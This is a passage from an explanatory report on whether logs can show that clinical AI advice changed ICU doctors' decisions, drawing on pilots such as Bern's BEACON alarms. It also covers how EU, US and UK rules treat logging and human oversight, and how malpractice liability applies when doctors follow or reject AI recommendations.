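An investigator can remove a result and rerun the software to see what it relied on, as Bao and colleagues did, but can't repeat the doctor's decision without the software's advice. In the invented case at 03:12, the night doctor ordered 0.14 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline after the software had recommended 0.20. The advice changed her decision only if she would have ordered something else without it, and no log can show whether she would have.

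### From output to influence

A log might support four different claims about that recommendation, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The software produced it | The stored output, with its time and version | Whether it reached a screen |
| A screen displayed it | A message from the display or alarm system | Whether anyone looked |
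| The doctor saw it | A page she opened, an alert she acknowledged, or a record of her gaze | Whether she took it in, or already knew |
| It altered what she did | A comparison with what she would have done without it | Often, which individual decisions changed |

MedLog's outputs field can show that the software produced an output, but not that a doctor received it. The log of BEACON, the early-warning model in Bern, includes the first-hour alarms that the hospital withholds from doctors. An investigator who found one of these alarms might blame a doctor for ignoring a warning she never received.

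The EHR's audit log can help show what a doctor saw. In an example from *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, a worker opens a summary report at 06:33:11 and the patient's notes at 06:34:41. She may have read the report for 90 seconds, or spent most of that time answering a nurse's question.

These data are better for ruling out influence. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* points out that an audit log can show whether a clinician saw an important note immediately or hours after a colleague wrote it. If the night doctor first opened the recommendation at 05:00, it can't have changed an order she gave at 03:15, unless a colleague had already told her about it.

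How much a record can show depends on how the advice arrives. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, set out to track how primary care doctors responded to alerts in their electronic inboxes. A doctor has to open these alerts, which leaves a trace in the log. An alarm on a shared ICU monitor may leave no such trace, even if staff look at it.

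An acknowledgement links an alert to a person, but it may come too late to affect treatment. In a small sepsis trial, *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*, clinicians acknowledged all 48 alerts they were sent, but they did so before completing the recommended set of treatments in only 60% of cases in one group and 56% in another. In the remaining cases, the log would show that a clinician acknowledged the alert, even though the alert could not have prompted the treatment.

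### What the Bern pilot could establish

Noori and colleagues logged 212 emergency admissions in Bern, and their records show how much a hospital can learn without knowing whether anyone acted on the AI's advice.

Doctors in Bern had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all logged alarms did fall in the first hour. The hospital monitored patients for an average of 88 hours each, so that hour made up only about 1.1% of the monitored time and had roughly 15 times as many alarms as an even spread would give. These early alarms were about as frequent in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated. The hospital withholds alarms during that hour because staff are already at the bedside.

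This was a sensible use of the log, and it required evidence only of the model's output. The same was true when the team compared BEACON's accuracy between groups of patients. For circulatory failure, the area under the curve was 0.81 in women and 0.87 in men. For respiratory failure, it was 0.97 in patients under 50 and 0.82 in those aged 65 or over.

The log also showed an error that doctors could not have noticed at the bedside. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, BEACON's average estimate of risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors tend to order lactate tests when they are worried, so the model had partly learned to estimate a higher risk when a test was recent and a lower risk when it was not.

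The developers had looked for this problem before deployment and found only a minor effect. But they had left out moments when lactate or blood pressure data were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

A log that stores only "lactate 1.6, risk 0.01" (invented values) suggests that the patient is doing well. If the log also stored the age of the lactate result, it might show that nobody had checked the patient's lactate since the day before. After a missed deterioration, an investigator needs to know how old the result was, because a low score based on old data could have reassured a doctor who had good reason to worry.

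The low score could also reinforce itself, because if a doctor postpones the next lactate test in response, the last result gets older and the score falls further. Nobody has shown that this happened in Bern, but Noori and colleagues warn that BEACON may influence the behaviour its predictions depend on.

### Did the alarms cause more lactate tests?

The team looked for such an influence by comparing the four hours after a circulatory failure alarm with the four hours after randomly chosen moments without an alarm. These moments came from the same patients, within a 72-hour window around the alarm. The team counted only alarms that followed at least eight hours without one, so that each gave the staff new information.

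Doctors tested lactate in 74% of the periods after an alarm and 60% of the comparison periods. The hazard ratio was 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62), so at any point in the four hours, a patient who had not yet been tested was 1.84 times as likely to get a test if there had been an alarm.

Doctors might have ordered the lactate tests even without the alarms, because a patient's falling blood pressure can both trigger the alarm and worry the doctor. Using each patient as their own comparison removes differences such as age and diagnosis, but a moment when the patient is getting worse still isn't comparable with one when the patient is stable.

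An invented example shows that a useless alarm could produce the same figures. Suppose doctors test lactate in 80% of four-hour periods when a patient is deteriorating and 55% of other periods, and pay no attention to BEACON. If patients are deteriorating at 76% of alarms and 20% of comparison moments, the testing rates are

after an alarm: 0.76 × 80% + 0.24 × 55% = 74%

comparison moments: 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 55% = 60%.

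Noori and colleagues adjusted for the time since the last laboratory measurement, which removes part of the problem, but they did not adjust for its result. A lactate of 3.5 mmol/L can help to trigger an alarm, and many doctors would repeat a test that high within a few hours even without the alarm. Noori and colleagues state that the association does not establish causality.

Even if the alarms caused the whole rise, 60 of every 74 periods with a test after an alarm would have included a test anyway. An investigator who finds an alarm at 02:00 and a lactate order at 02:20 therefore can't assume that the alarm prompted the order. If a hospital grades such links in MedLog, a link based only on closeness in time should get a low grade.

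### Alerts sent to someone outside the patient's care

A second MedLog pilot, in an ICU in Ho Chi Minh City, directly recorded responses to alerts. Fifteen patients with tetanus wore pulse sensors. A model estimated the probability of severe disease from the pulse waveform and raised an alert when it exceeded 50%. The pilot logged 3,406 alerts over 289 days. The software classed an alert as "handled" if a clinician interacted with it and "ignored" if not.

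The alerts went to a study clinician who was not involved in the patient's care, and the treating staff did not know about them. A "handled" alert therefore shows that one doctor looked into it, but not that anyone changed the treatment. One advantage of this arrangement is that it shows how quickly the treating staff recognised severe tetanus unaided, a comparison missing from most logs.

The two labels are also weak evidence of whether the clinician agreed. The study clinicians were more likely to judge alerts correct as patients became more severely ill, but they were also more likely to ignore alerts about the most severely ill patients. Noori and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored these alerts because of alert fatigue, because they were unsure what the alerts meant, or because the patients were already obviously ill. If the last explanation is right, a clinician could ignore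 an alert because she agreed with it.

The clinician was sometimes wrong to dismiss an alert. In one patient whose tetanus was becoming severe, the clinician confirmed eight alerts but dismissed or doubted five others in the six hours before the patient reached the most severe grade.

Clinicians commented on only about a third of the alerts (1,105), and the analysis of responses covers only 06:00 to 16:00, when clinicians were available. It therefore leaves out the nights, when the model gave a probability of at least 90% for 39.8% of alerts, compared with 14.6% during the day. If the team had included the nights, "ignored" would often have meant that nobody was there to respond.

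### Recording the plan before and after

A hospital can better judge whether the AI changed a decision if it asks doctors for their plan before they see the advice. Without that record, agreement between the doctor and the software is easily mistaken for influence. Sivaraman and colleagues compared their sepsis model's recommendations with the treatment real patients had received from doctors who never saw the recommendations. The two matched in 90.5% of decisions about whether to give no vasopressor, one or several, and in 67.6% of decisions about fluids. If a hospital had installed the model and found that doctors "followed" its vasopressor advice 90% of the time, the model would have seemed very influential, even though doctors agreed with it that often without seeing its advice.

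The before-and-after doses in the simulation by Festor and colleagues are far better evidence that the AI changed decisions than agreement alone, but doctors may have changed some doses just because they were asked twice. No doctor in the simulation was asked twice without seeing advice in between. A hospital could measure this effect by occasionally asking for a second plan before revealing the recommendation.

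On a real unit, the patient's condition can also change between the plan and the order. The night doctor planned 0.12 at 03:10 and ordered 0.14 at 03:15. The recommendation may have led her to change the plan, but so may a further fall in blood pressure during those five minutes, so the log needs the readings from both times. If doctors are reluctant to abandon a written plan, the log will also understate how much the advice would influence them in ordinary use.

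When an alarm sounds, a doctor usually has no plan to record, but she can record a prediction beforehand. Burger, Pasquier and colleagues compared ICU clinicians' predictions of organ failure with those of machine learning models in *A study on intensive care early event prediction*. Their early results favour the models. A unit that collected such predictions could tell whether a doctor already expected a patient to deteriorate when the alarm sounded. If she did, the alarm probably gave her little new information. But a doctor who has just been asked about circulatory failure is more likely to watch for it, so collecting predictions can change the behaviour the unit is trying to measure.

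### Switching the advice off at random

The fairest comparison is between visible and silent output assigned at random, as Wilson and colleagues did with their kidney alerts. In Bern, this would mean comparing how often doctors tested lactate after visible and silent alarms. If they tested 72% of patients after silent alarms, the visible alarms would account for only two of the 14 percentage points, but if they tested 60%, the visible alarms would account for all 14.

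In the kidney trial, visible alerts led to slightly more fluid treatment, but more than nine in ten of the alert-group patients given fluid would probably have received it without an alert. It is impossible to tell from the trial which patients those were.

Randomising patients within one unit has a weakness, because the same staff look after both groups. *Negative Spillover* (2023) discusses an ICU trial in which hospital deaths fell by more than half among patients monitored with an additional machine learning alert. The alerts may have drawn staff towards those patients and away from the others. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of patients would die without any alerts, and that alerts lower this to 18% in one group but distract staff enough to raise it to 21% in the other. The trial would show a benefit of three percentage points, but only two would come from helping the alert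 group, and the third would come from harm to the comparison group.

Doctors also change as they get used to the software. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, split the effect of advice into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

The immediate effect is the change in a doctor's decisions when she first sees the advice, and the habituation effect is the further change after she has seen it repeatedly. A trial that shows advice for half the patients gives doctors only half the normal exposure. Suppose a doctor agrees with the software in 50% of cases without seeing its advice, 60% when she first sees it, and 80% after months of seeing it every time. If her reliance grows in proportion to her exposure, she will reach only about 70% in the trial. The trial would then measure a 20-point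 rise in agreement, while full use would produce a 30-point rise.

Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such software dealt with this problem. They propose a trial in which some doctors always get the advice, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. Researchers could then separate the two effects and see whether doctors make worse decisions after losing the software than if they had never used it. But the design needs many doctors and assumes that the advice one doctor sees does not affect another's decisions. That assumption is hard to defend in an ICU, where doctors hand over the same patients several times a day.

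Randomising whole units avoids some of these difficulties. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON (BEACON)* page describes the Bern trial (NCT07119411), which supplied the patients for the MedLog pilot. The trial divides two ICU units into four sub-units and gives half of them BEACON. The sub-units later swap, with a two-week gap in which the trial enrols nobody. The researchers stop following any patient still in a sub-unit at the swap. They plan to include 1,962 patients.

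The trial has not yet published results. According to its registry entry, as copied by Syfrah (2025), the last patient is expected to complete the main follow-up in May 2027. The researchers will compare each BEACON patient with every control patient of similar severity. If only one of the two is alive after 28 days, that patient "wins". Otherwise they compare how many organs failed, and then how poorly the circulation and lungs functioned.

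This should show whether BEACON helps patients, which matters more than whether it prompts lactate tests. But none of the listed outcomes is a decision, so a negative result would be as hard to interpret as those in the trials Munoz and colleagues reviewed. MedLog could help interpret such a result, but the pilot covered only patients in the BEACON group, so it had no silent alarms for comparison. Two weeks may also be too short for doctors to lose habits they learned from the software.

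### What doctors say influenced them

Asking the doctor is much cheaper than running a trial, and for a single decision it may be the only option. A doctor can also explain things that comparing groups can't reveal, such as why she chose 0.14 for this patient. But people often misjudge what influenced them.

In the prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors rated the usefulness of the AI's explanations at about 2 out of 5. These ratings were unrelated to how closely their doses followed the advice that came with an explanation. A doctor's opinion of an explanation may therefore not show whether it affected the dose she prescribed.

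Doctors may also leave the AI's influence out of what they write. Sivaraman and colleagues collected written comments from 158 physicians, and only seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder or look at the case again. The questions were open-ended, so others may have had the same experience but written about something else.

A reason written after the event is even weaker evidence, because the doctor may by then know how the patient did. If the patient improved on 0.14, the doctor may honestly remember making a careful judgement, and if the patient deteriorated, she may honestly remember the software's advice as more persuasive than it was.

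Specific reasons are more useful than "clinical judgement", which could explain any dose, because an investigator can check them. "The lactate was six hours old" matches the stored input, and an audit log showing that she opened the laboratory results at 03:13 would support it further. This doesn't prove that the old lactate was her actual reason, but it makes it unlikely that she invented the reason at the end of her shift.

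### When people know about the log

Clinicians may act differently because they know the hospital is recording them. The physician who told Sivaraman and colleagues about feeling watched by the AI also spent more time thinking about the patient. That may be good for patients, but it makes the effect of the advice hard to separate from the effect of feeling watched. A randomised comparison partly solves this problem if the hospital logs both groups in the same way.

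Targets are a greater danger. Noori and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it. If managers in a unit like Bern's decided that a good doctor tests lactate within four hours of an alarm, the 74% could rise to 95% in a month. Some doctors would order the test just to have it logged, and patients would have blood taken for results that nobody needed. Noori and colleagues recommend that hospitals specify in advance how they will analyse the records and who is accountable for the results. This makes it harder to choose a flattering measure later, but it will not stop doctors from ordering lactate tests just to meet a target.

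## What do regulators require?

The MedLog pilots in Bern and Ho Chi Minh City were research projects, and a hospital without a research team might not keep a log of its AI unless the law requires one. The European Union has passed such a law, but it won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and a reform now before the European Parliament could exempt devices from most of it. American law mainly determines which software the government reviews before sale. The British government has accepted 44 recommendations but has not yet turned them into rules.

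### Which ICU software is high-risk in the EU

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, concern AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

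The Medical Device Regulation is on the EU AI Act's list of product laws. It sorts devices into classes, and a notified body (an independent organisation that governments appoint to check products) has to assess nearly everything above the lowest class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body checks all three classes, so a commercial noradrenaline recommender would be high-risk under the AI Act. In *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) give appointment scheduling as an example of low-risk software.

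Under certain conditions, the Medical Device Regulation lets hospitals build software for their own patients without a notified body. As Article 6 of the AI Act is worded, a deterioration model that a university hospital writes for its own ICU may therefore not count as high-risk, even if it does the same job as a commercial one. That would be a considerable gap, because so many models in this field come from university hospitals.

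A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), has also narrowed the term "safety component". According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance will not automatically count as high-risk if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. A feature that rearranges a ventilator's display would probably fall outside the new definition. A feature that predicts low blood pressure is harder to classify. A supplier could argue that it only assists the anaesthetist, but a missed prediction could leave a patient untreated. The new definition does not affect software that is a medical device in its own right, because such software can be high-risk without being a component of another product.

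### When the duties start

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards suppliers need to show compliance were not ready. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, it moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Guides written before the change now have the wrong dates, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues, which gives August 2026.

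A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. An ICU that buys a sepsis model in 2027 might therefore use it for years outside the Act, while a rival product launched in September 2028 would have to comply immediately. This rewards suppliers for leaving old models unchanged, which is unfortunate because the technology needs regular updates. Cooley lists a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so public hospitals will need to find out whether they count as public authorities.

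### What the log has to contain

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically for as long as it is in use. The log has to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the product after sale, and monitor it in operation. The Act sets out these purposes but, unlike MedLog, does not list the fields that a medical device should record.

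Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents for only one technology, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article sets no such minimum for a system that recommends a drug dose.

An investigator of the invented case at 03:12 would need the log to include the recommended dose of 0.20 mcg/kg/min and the six-hour-old lactate result it was based on, as well as the time, the software version and any error messages. A supplier could claim that the last three were enough. The purposes in Article 12 favour the fuller log, because nobody can identify some risks, such as BEACON's problem with old lactate results, without the inputs. But until the standards are finished, a hospital that wants inputs and outputs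 in the log should require them in its contract.

Articles 19 and 26 require the supplier and the hospital each to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A log entry from 1 March could therefore be deleted on 1 September, while German law requires doctors to keep the patient's notes for ten years after treatment ends. A family that asks questions a year later might find the order for 0.14 in the notes but no record of the recommendation that preceded it.

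The words "under their control" matter most when the model runs in the cloud, because the supplier may then hold the whole log and the hospital may have nothing to keep. The Act would not by itself give the hospital a copy, so the contract should also provide for one.

### Oversight on paper

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot odd behaviour, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system in a safe state. With a closed-loop noradrenaline pump, cutting off the infusion could be the most dangerous option, so a safe stop would need to keep the drug running while a person takes over.

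Unusually for a law, Article 14 names a psychological effect, automation bias. The supplier has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when it gives recommendations for people to act on. But the trained physicians in the Lahore trial showed that awareness is not enough to prevent automation bias. A supplier might try to meet this requirement with a warning in the manual and a slide in the training course, but neither would be likely to help overseers much at 03:12.

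Article 14 also sets no standard for how well oversight must work. It would not clearly rule out a device whose users stopped only 40% of unsafe recommendations, compared with 83% in the Imperial simulation. A regulator could ask suppliers to plant errors in a simulation and report how many the users caught, as Festor and colleagues did. The Act does not require such a test, but it gives a notified body grounds to ask how a supplier knows that its oversight measures work.

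### What hospitals have to do

A hospital that uses a high-risk system is a deployer, and its main duties are in Article 26. It must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities.

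A hospital must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Including authority is an advance for nurses like those in the National Nurses United survey who could not override the software. The list covers most of what meaningful oversight requires, but it omits time. A hospital could argue that it had complied by naming a well-trained consultant who has four minutes for each patient. A court or regulator might read "necessary support" as including time, but the duty would be clearer if the Act had mentioned it.

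Under Article 25, a hospital can also take on the supplier's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. Adjusting an alarm threshold within the supplier's permitted range should not count as a substantial modification. Retraining a sepsis model on local patients can make its alerts more accurate, but it is more likely to count.

Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for any hospital with a turnover below €500 million. Each member state decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined. Dennstädt and colleagues cite a study for the European Commission in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. The Omnibus has since softened the Act's general duty to train staff in AI. Hospitals and suppliers no longer have to "ensure" AI literacy, and the Commission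 and member states must help them develop it. The training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems is separate.

### Who can ask for an explanation

Article 86 lets a person ask a deployer what part an AI system played in a decision about them and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Refusing someone an ICU bed would surely be serious enough.

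The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III. A noradrenaline recommender or a hypotension monitor is high-risk because it is a medical device under Annex I, so a patient harmed by its advice has no such right. Dennstädt and colleagues describe explanations on request as a general duty of hospitals, which goes further than the article. They also treat the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 as mandatory for hospitals, but it too applies only to Annex III systems.

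Annex III includes systems for triaging patients in emergency care. Software that ranked new arrivals for intensive care might therefore fall under Article 86, while software that chose their treatment after admission would not. The line could be hard to draw in cases like the Vienna experiment, where doctors imagined allocating scarce ICU beds among ward patients who were critically ill but already in hospital.

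### The reform that could take devices out of the Act

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the Medical Device Regulation that would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in Section B. The EU can instead write similar requirements into the law for that type of product. The Omnibus has already moved machinery to Section B, and Cooley notes that the Commission now has to add suitable health and safety requirements to the machinery rules.

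The argument for the move is that it would reduce duplication. A supplier already has to satisfy a notified body about risk management, clinical evidence, software design and follow-up after sale. Doing much of this again under a second law costs money and may delay useful products. *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*, published by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that speakers at a conference in Barcelona wanted a simpler framework for AI in healthcare products.

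On the other side, the TÜV association, which represents German testing and inspection companies, warned in September 2026 against letting medical devices leave the AI Act as a side effect of the reform (statement in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). Its members earn money from testing, so it has an interest in keeping the rules. But the two laws do have different aims. Dennstädt and colleagues describe the device rules as dealing with clinical safety and performance, and the AI Act with transparency, bias and fundamental rights.

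If devices moved to Section B, the more serious loss for an ICU would be Article 26, which requires hospitals to assign competent overseers with authority and to keep logs. Device law mainly addresses manufacturers, and adding requirements for them would not replace the hospital's duties. A sensible compromise would be to let one body assess the product under one set of rules and keep hospitals' duties as they are.

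The European Parliament's public health committee has approved its version of the reform, which RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes as largely keeping the original proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December 2026. The reform becomes law only if Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the same text, so a hospital planning for August 2028 cannot yet be sure which of these duties it will have.

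### When American software escapes review

In the United States, the first legal question is whether a decision support system is a medical device at all. If it is, the FDA regulates it and usually reviews it before sale. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system.
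2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes and results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion reflects the reason for the exemption. A doctor who can check why the software recommends 0.20 remains the safeguard, much as when she consults a textbook. If she can't check, the patient depends on the software being right, and the government has a reason to test it before doctors use it. The FDA wants suppliers to describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations and what evidence supports it, and to give the doctor the patient information used for each one.

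The fourth criterion is whether the doctor has the opportunity to review the basis for the recommendation, and experiments on explanations suggest that this opportunity often changes little. Software could meet the criterion with a well-designed explanation that few doctors use.

The FDA's guidance excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, because a clinician under pressure is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. This reasoning applies in the operating theatre, where a two-minute warning of low blood pressure leaves no time for a proper check. A four-hourly fluid recommendation is harder to classify, since a doctor could review it on a quiet morning but not during a resuscitation.

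Software that analyses waveforms, such as the arterial pressure curve used by the Hypotension Prediction Index, fails the first criterion because the FDA counts repeated or continuous measurements as a pattern. It is therefore a device, however well its output is explained. A single lactate result is ordinary medical information. Intensive care also produces plenty of data between these extremes, such as a blood pressure stored every few minutes, and a supplier and the FDA could disagree about how to classify it.

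The January 2026 version of the guidance is more permissive on one point. The FDA had previously interpreted the third criterion as requiring a list of options, so software that offered a single recommendation was a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This should not help a noradrenaline recommender much, because several doses are usually reasonable in septic shock.

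A company that believes its product meets the four criteria can sell it without asking the FDA, so software may reach an ICU without any outside review. A hospital can ask for the company's written reasoning, and the explanation about time-critical use should be informative.

No general FDA rule requires software regulated as a medical device to store every recommendation it makes, although the agency can ask for records when it reviews a particular product. American privacy law requires hospitals to record activity in computer systems that hold patient data, but the resulting audit logs do not capture the software's advice.

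### The American health-record rules

For a short time, hospitals received more information about their AI under a second set of federal rules. These rules cover government-certified EHR software, which nearly all American hospitals use. They required 31 details about each predictive tool, including its purpose, its inputs and the uses it was unsuitable for. The October 2026 rule no longer requires these details.

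These details described a model in general. A doctor could learn from them that nobody had tested a sepsis model in intensive care, but not that today's score was based on an old lactate result.

Another part of the 2024 rules came closer to requiring decision traceability. Certified software had to be able to export feedback on decision support, including the advice given, the action taken, the user, the date and the place. This covered advice based on fixed rules, such as drug interaction warnings, but not predictive models. Clinicians did not have to leave comments. A hospital could ask its supplier to extend the export to its AI tools, since the technical work is mostly done.

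HealthLeaders, a magazine for hospital executives, argues that dropping certification requirements reduces what vendors must report but does not remove a hospital's legal exposure. Hospital groups will have to decide whether to keep standards higher than the government requires. Large groups can probably get the same 31 details by contract. A small hospital with one EHR supplier has less bargaining power and gained most from the federal rule.

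### What the British Commission recommended

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The Commission took evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports broad public support for AI in healthcare, provided there are strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight, and openness about when AI is in use.

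On oversight, the Commission mostly addresses the organisations around the clinician. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes an approach in which manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. Contracts should specify which risk controls the manufacturer provides and which the hospital provides, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". An ICU's contract could state in advance who checks the pump's clock and who tells the night doctor that the model has changed.

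The Commission also wants the MHRA to advise manufacturers on human factors (how people use equipment in practice) during design and testing. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), from HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, welcomes this. If the advice led manufacturers to test whether tired doctors notice wrong doses, it could do more for oversight than a general duty to be aware of automation bias. According to Patient Safety Learning, health professionals who gave evidence warned that a lack of AI-specific training increases the risk of automation bias.

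The proposals on monitoring are the most developed. The Commission recommends monitoring AI devices for as long as they are in use, with regular performance reports and a way for manufacturers to report when a model gets worse. New models could enter use in stages, under close supervision at first, in hospitals that can show they are ready. Manufacturers that break the law could face fines. The Commission also found that manufacturers had put many AI products in the lowest risk class themselves, and that some may need more scrutiny before use.

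Neither HTN's account nor the MHRA's mentions a log of individual AI outputs. Performance reports can show that a sepsis model has become less accurate over six months, but not what was on one doctor's screen. A unit would need to keep that record for its own reasons. Keeping it might also help the unit qualify as an early user under staged authorisation.

The government accepted all 44 of the AI Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026. The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) promises draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers can change AI devices after approval, a consultation in 2027 on which software counts as a device and in what class, and a full timetable by spring 2027. The MHRA has also opened a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory ideas on real products. This phase will focus on how to monitor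 devices once they are in use. The government's acceptance is a firm political commitment, but it places no new legal duty on ICUs.

### Who must log, keep and oversee

Neither the AI Act nor the American rules require a doctor to record why she accepted or rejected a recommendation, and the published accounts of the British proposals do not mention such a duty. The AI Act's logs are automatic, so they would contain a reason only if the software prompted the doctor to enter one. Ordinary professional rules require doctors to document the treatment they give, but not all the advice they reject. A hospital that wants to know why the night doctor chose 0.14 therefore has to ask her itself.

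| Rules | Who must log what | For how long | Who must oversee | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: medical devices that a notified body assesses | Supplier builds in automatic logging; supplier and hospital keep the logs they control | At least six months | Competent, trained people with authority, assigned by the hospital | 2 August 2028, unless the device reform changes this |
| EU AI Act: emergency triage under Annex III | The same | At least six months | The same | 2 December 2027 |
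| US device law | No general duty to log each AI output | Not set | No general duty on hospitals to name an overseer | Already in force |
| US privacy law | Hospital records activity in systems that hold patient data | No period specific to AI output | Does not cover clinical oversight | Already in force |
| US certified health records | Software had to display 31 details about each predictive tool, not log its outputs | Not set | Not covered | January 2025; ended by the October 2026 rule |
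| UK Commission's proposals | Manufacturers would report on performance | Not set | Manufacturers, hospitals and professionals would share responsibility | Timetable due by spring 2027 |

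## Who answers for the decision, and does the record protect or expose them?

The night doctor has no legal duty to write down why she ordered 0.14 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline when the software recommended 0.20. But if her patient dies and his family sues, her reason may matter a great deal. In countries such as Britain, Germany and the United States, the family would have to prove negligence, which means showing that she owed the patient a duty of care, that her treatment fell below what a reasonable doctor would have provided in the same circumstances, and that this caused his death.

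Under the English test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did, provided their view has a logical basis (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021, *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*). American courts have traditionally looked at what other doctors in the specialty usually do. In May 2024, the American Law Institute approved a summary of malpractice law that relies less on custom (Medical Economics, 2025). Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, explains that under this summary common practice is no defence if it falls short of what doctors themselves regard as competent. In a court that followed this approach, a doctor who ignored a sepsis alert could not defend herself just by showing that all her colleagues ignore such alerts too.

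### Advice that proves right or wrong

A doctor who follows right AI advice or rejects wrong advice rarely faces a claim, because the patient usually comes to no harm. The harder cases are those in which the doctor follows wrong advice or rejects right advice. Price, Gerke and Cohen analysed these cases in 2019, and a chapter of the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) updates their analysis for American law. A doctor's liability depends mainly on whether the treatment she gave was standard care, and very little on whether the software was right.

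| What the doctor did | The software advised standard care | The software advised something unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | No harm, so no claim | No harm, so no claim |
| Rejected wrong advice | No harm, so no claim | No harm, so no claim |
| Followed wrong advice | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
| Rejected right advice | Probably liable | Probably not liable |

This gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. The AI Clinician, for example, sometimes recommended doses that doctors had rarely given. If a doctor followed such advice and the patient died, the doctor would struggle to call it standard care. Ignoring the advice would be fairly safe for the doctor, even if following it would have saved the patient. Many decisions are less clear-cut. Several noradrenaline doses are usually reasonable in septic shock, so both 0.14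 and 0.20 might be defensible, and a court might be more interested in whether the doctor came back to check the patient's response.

The law may change as AI becomes part of normal practice. The handbook chapter predicts that courts will protect doctors who follow unusual AI advice before they penalise doctors who refuse it. American courts generally accept the practice of a "respectable minority" of doctors, even if it is out of date.

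The family also has to prove causation, which is often difficult in intensive care because so many patients would have died anyway. An American court asks whether the doctor's error more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 30% of similar patients die on the right dose and 40% on the wrong one. Of every 40 patients who die on the wrong dose, 30 would have died on the right one, so the chance that the error caused a particular death is 10 in 40, or 25%. Even with a perfect log of the AI's advice, the family would lose unless the court also compensates people for a lost chance of survival.

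### What courts have decided

Most of the writing on liability is still analysis, because few cases have reached a judgment. When the handbook chapter appeared in 2024, no court had directly decided how an AI system changes the standard of care. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that experts still see few precedents.

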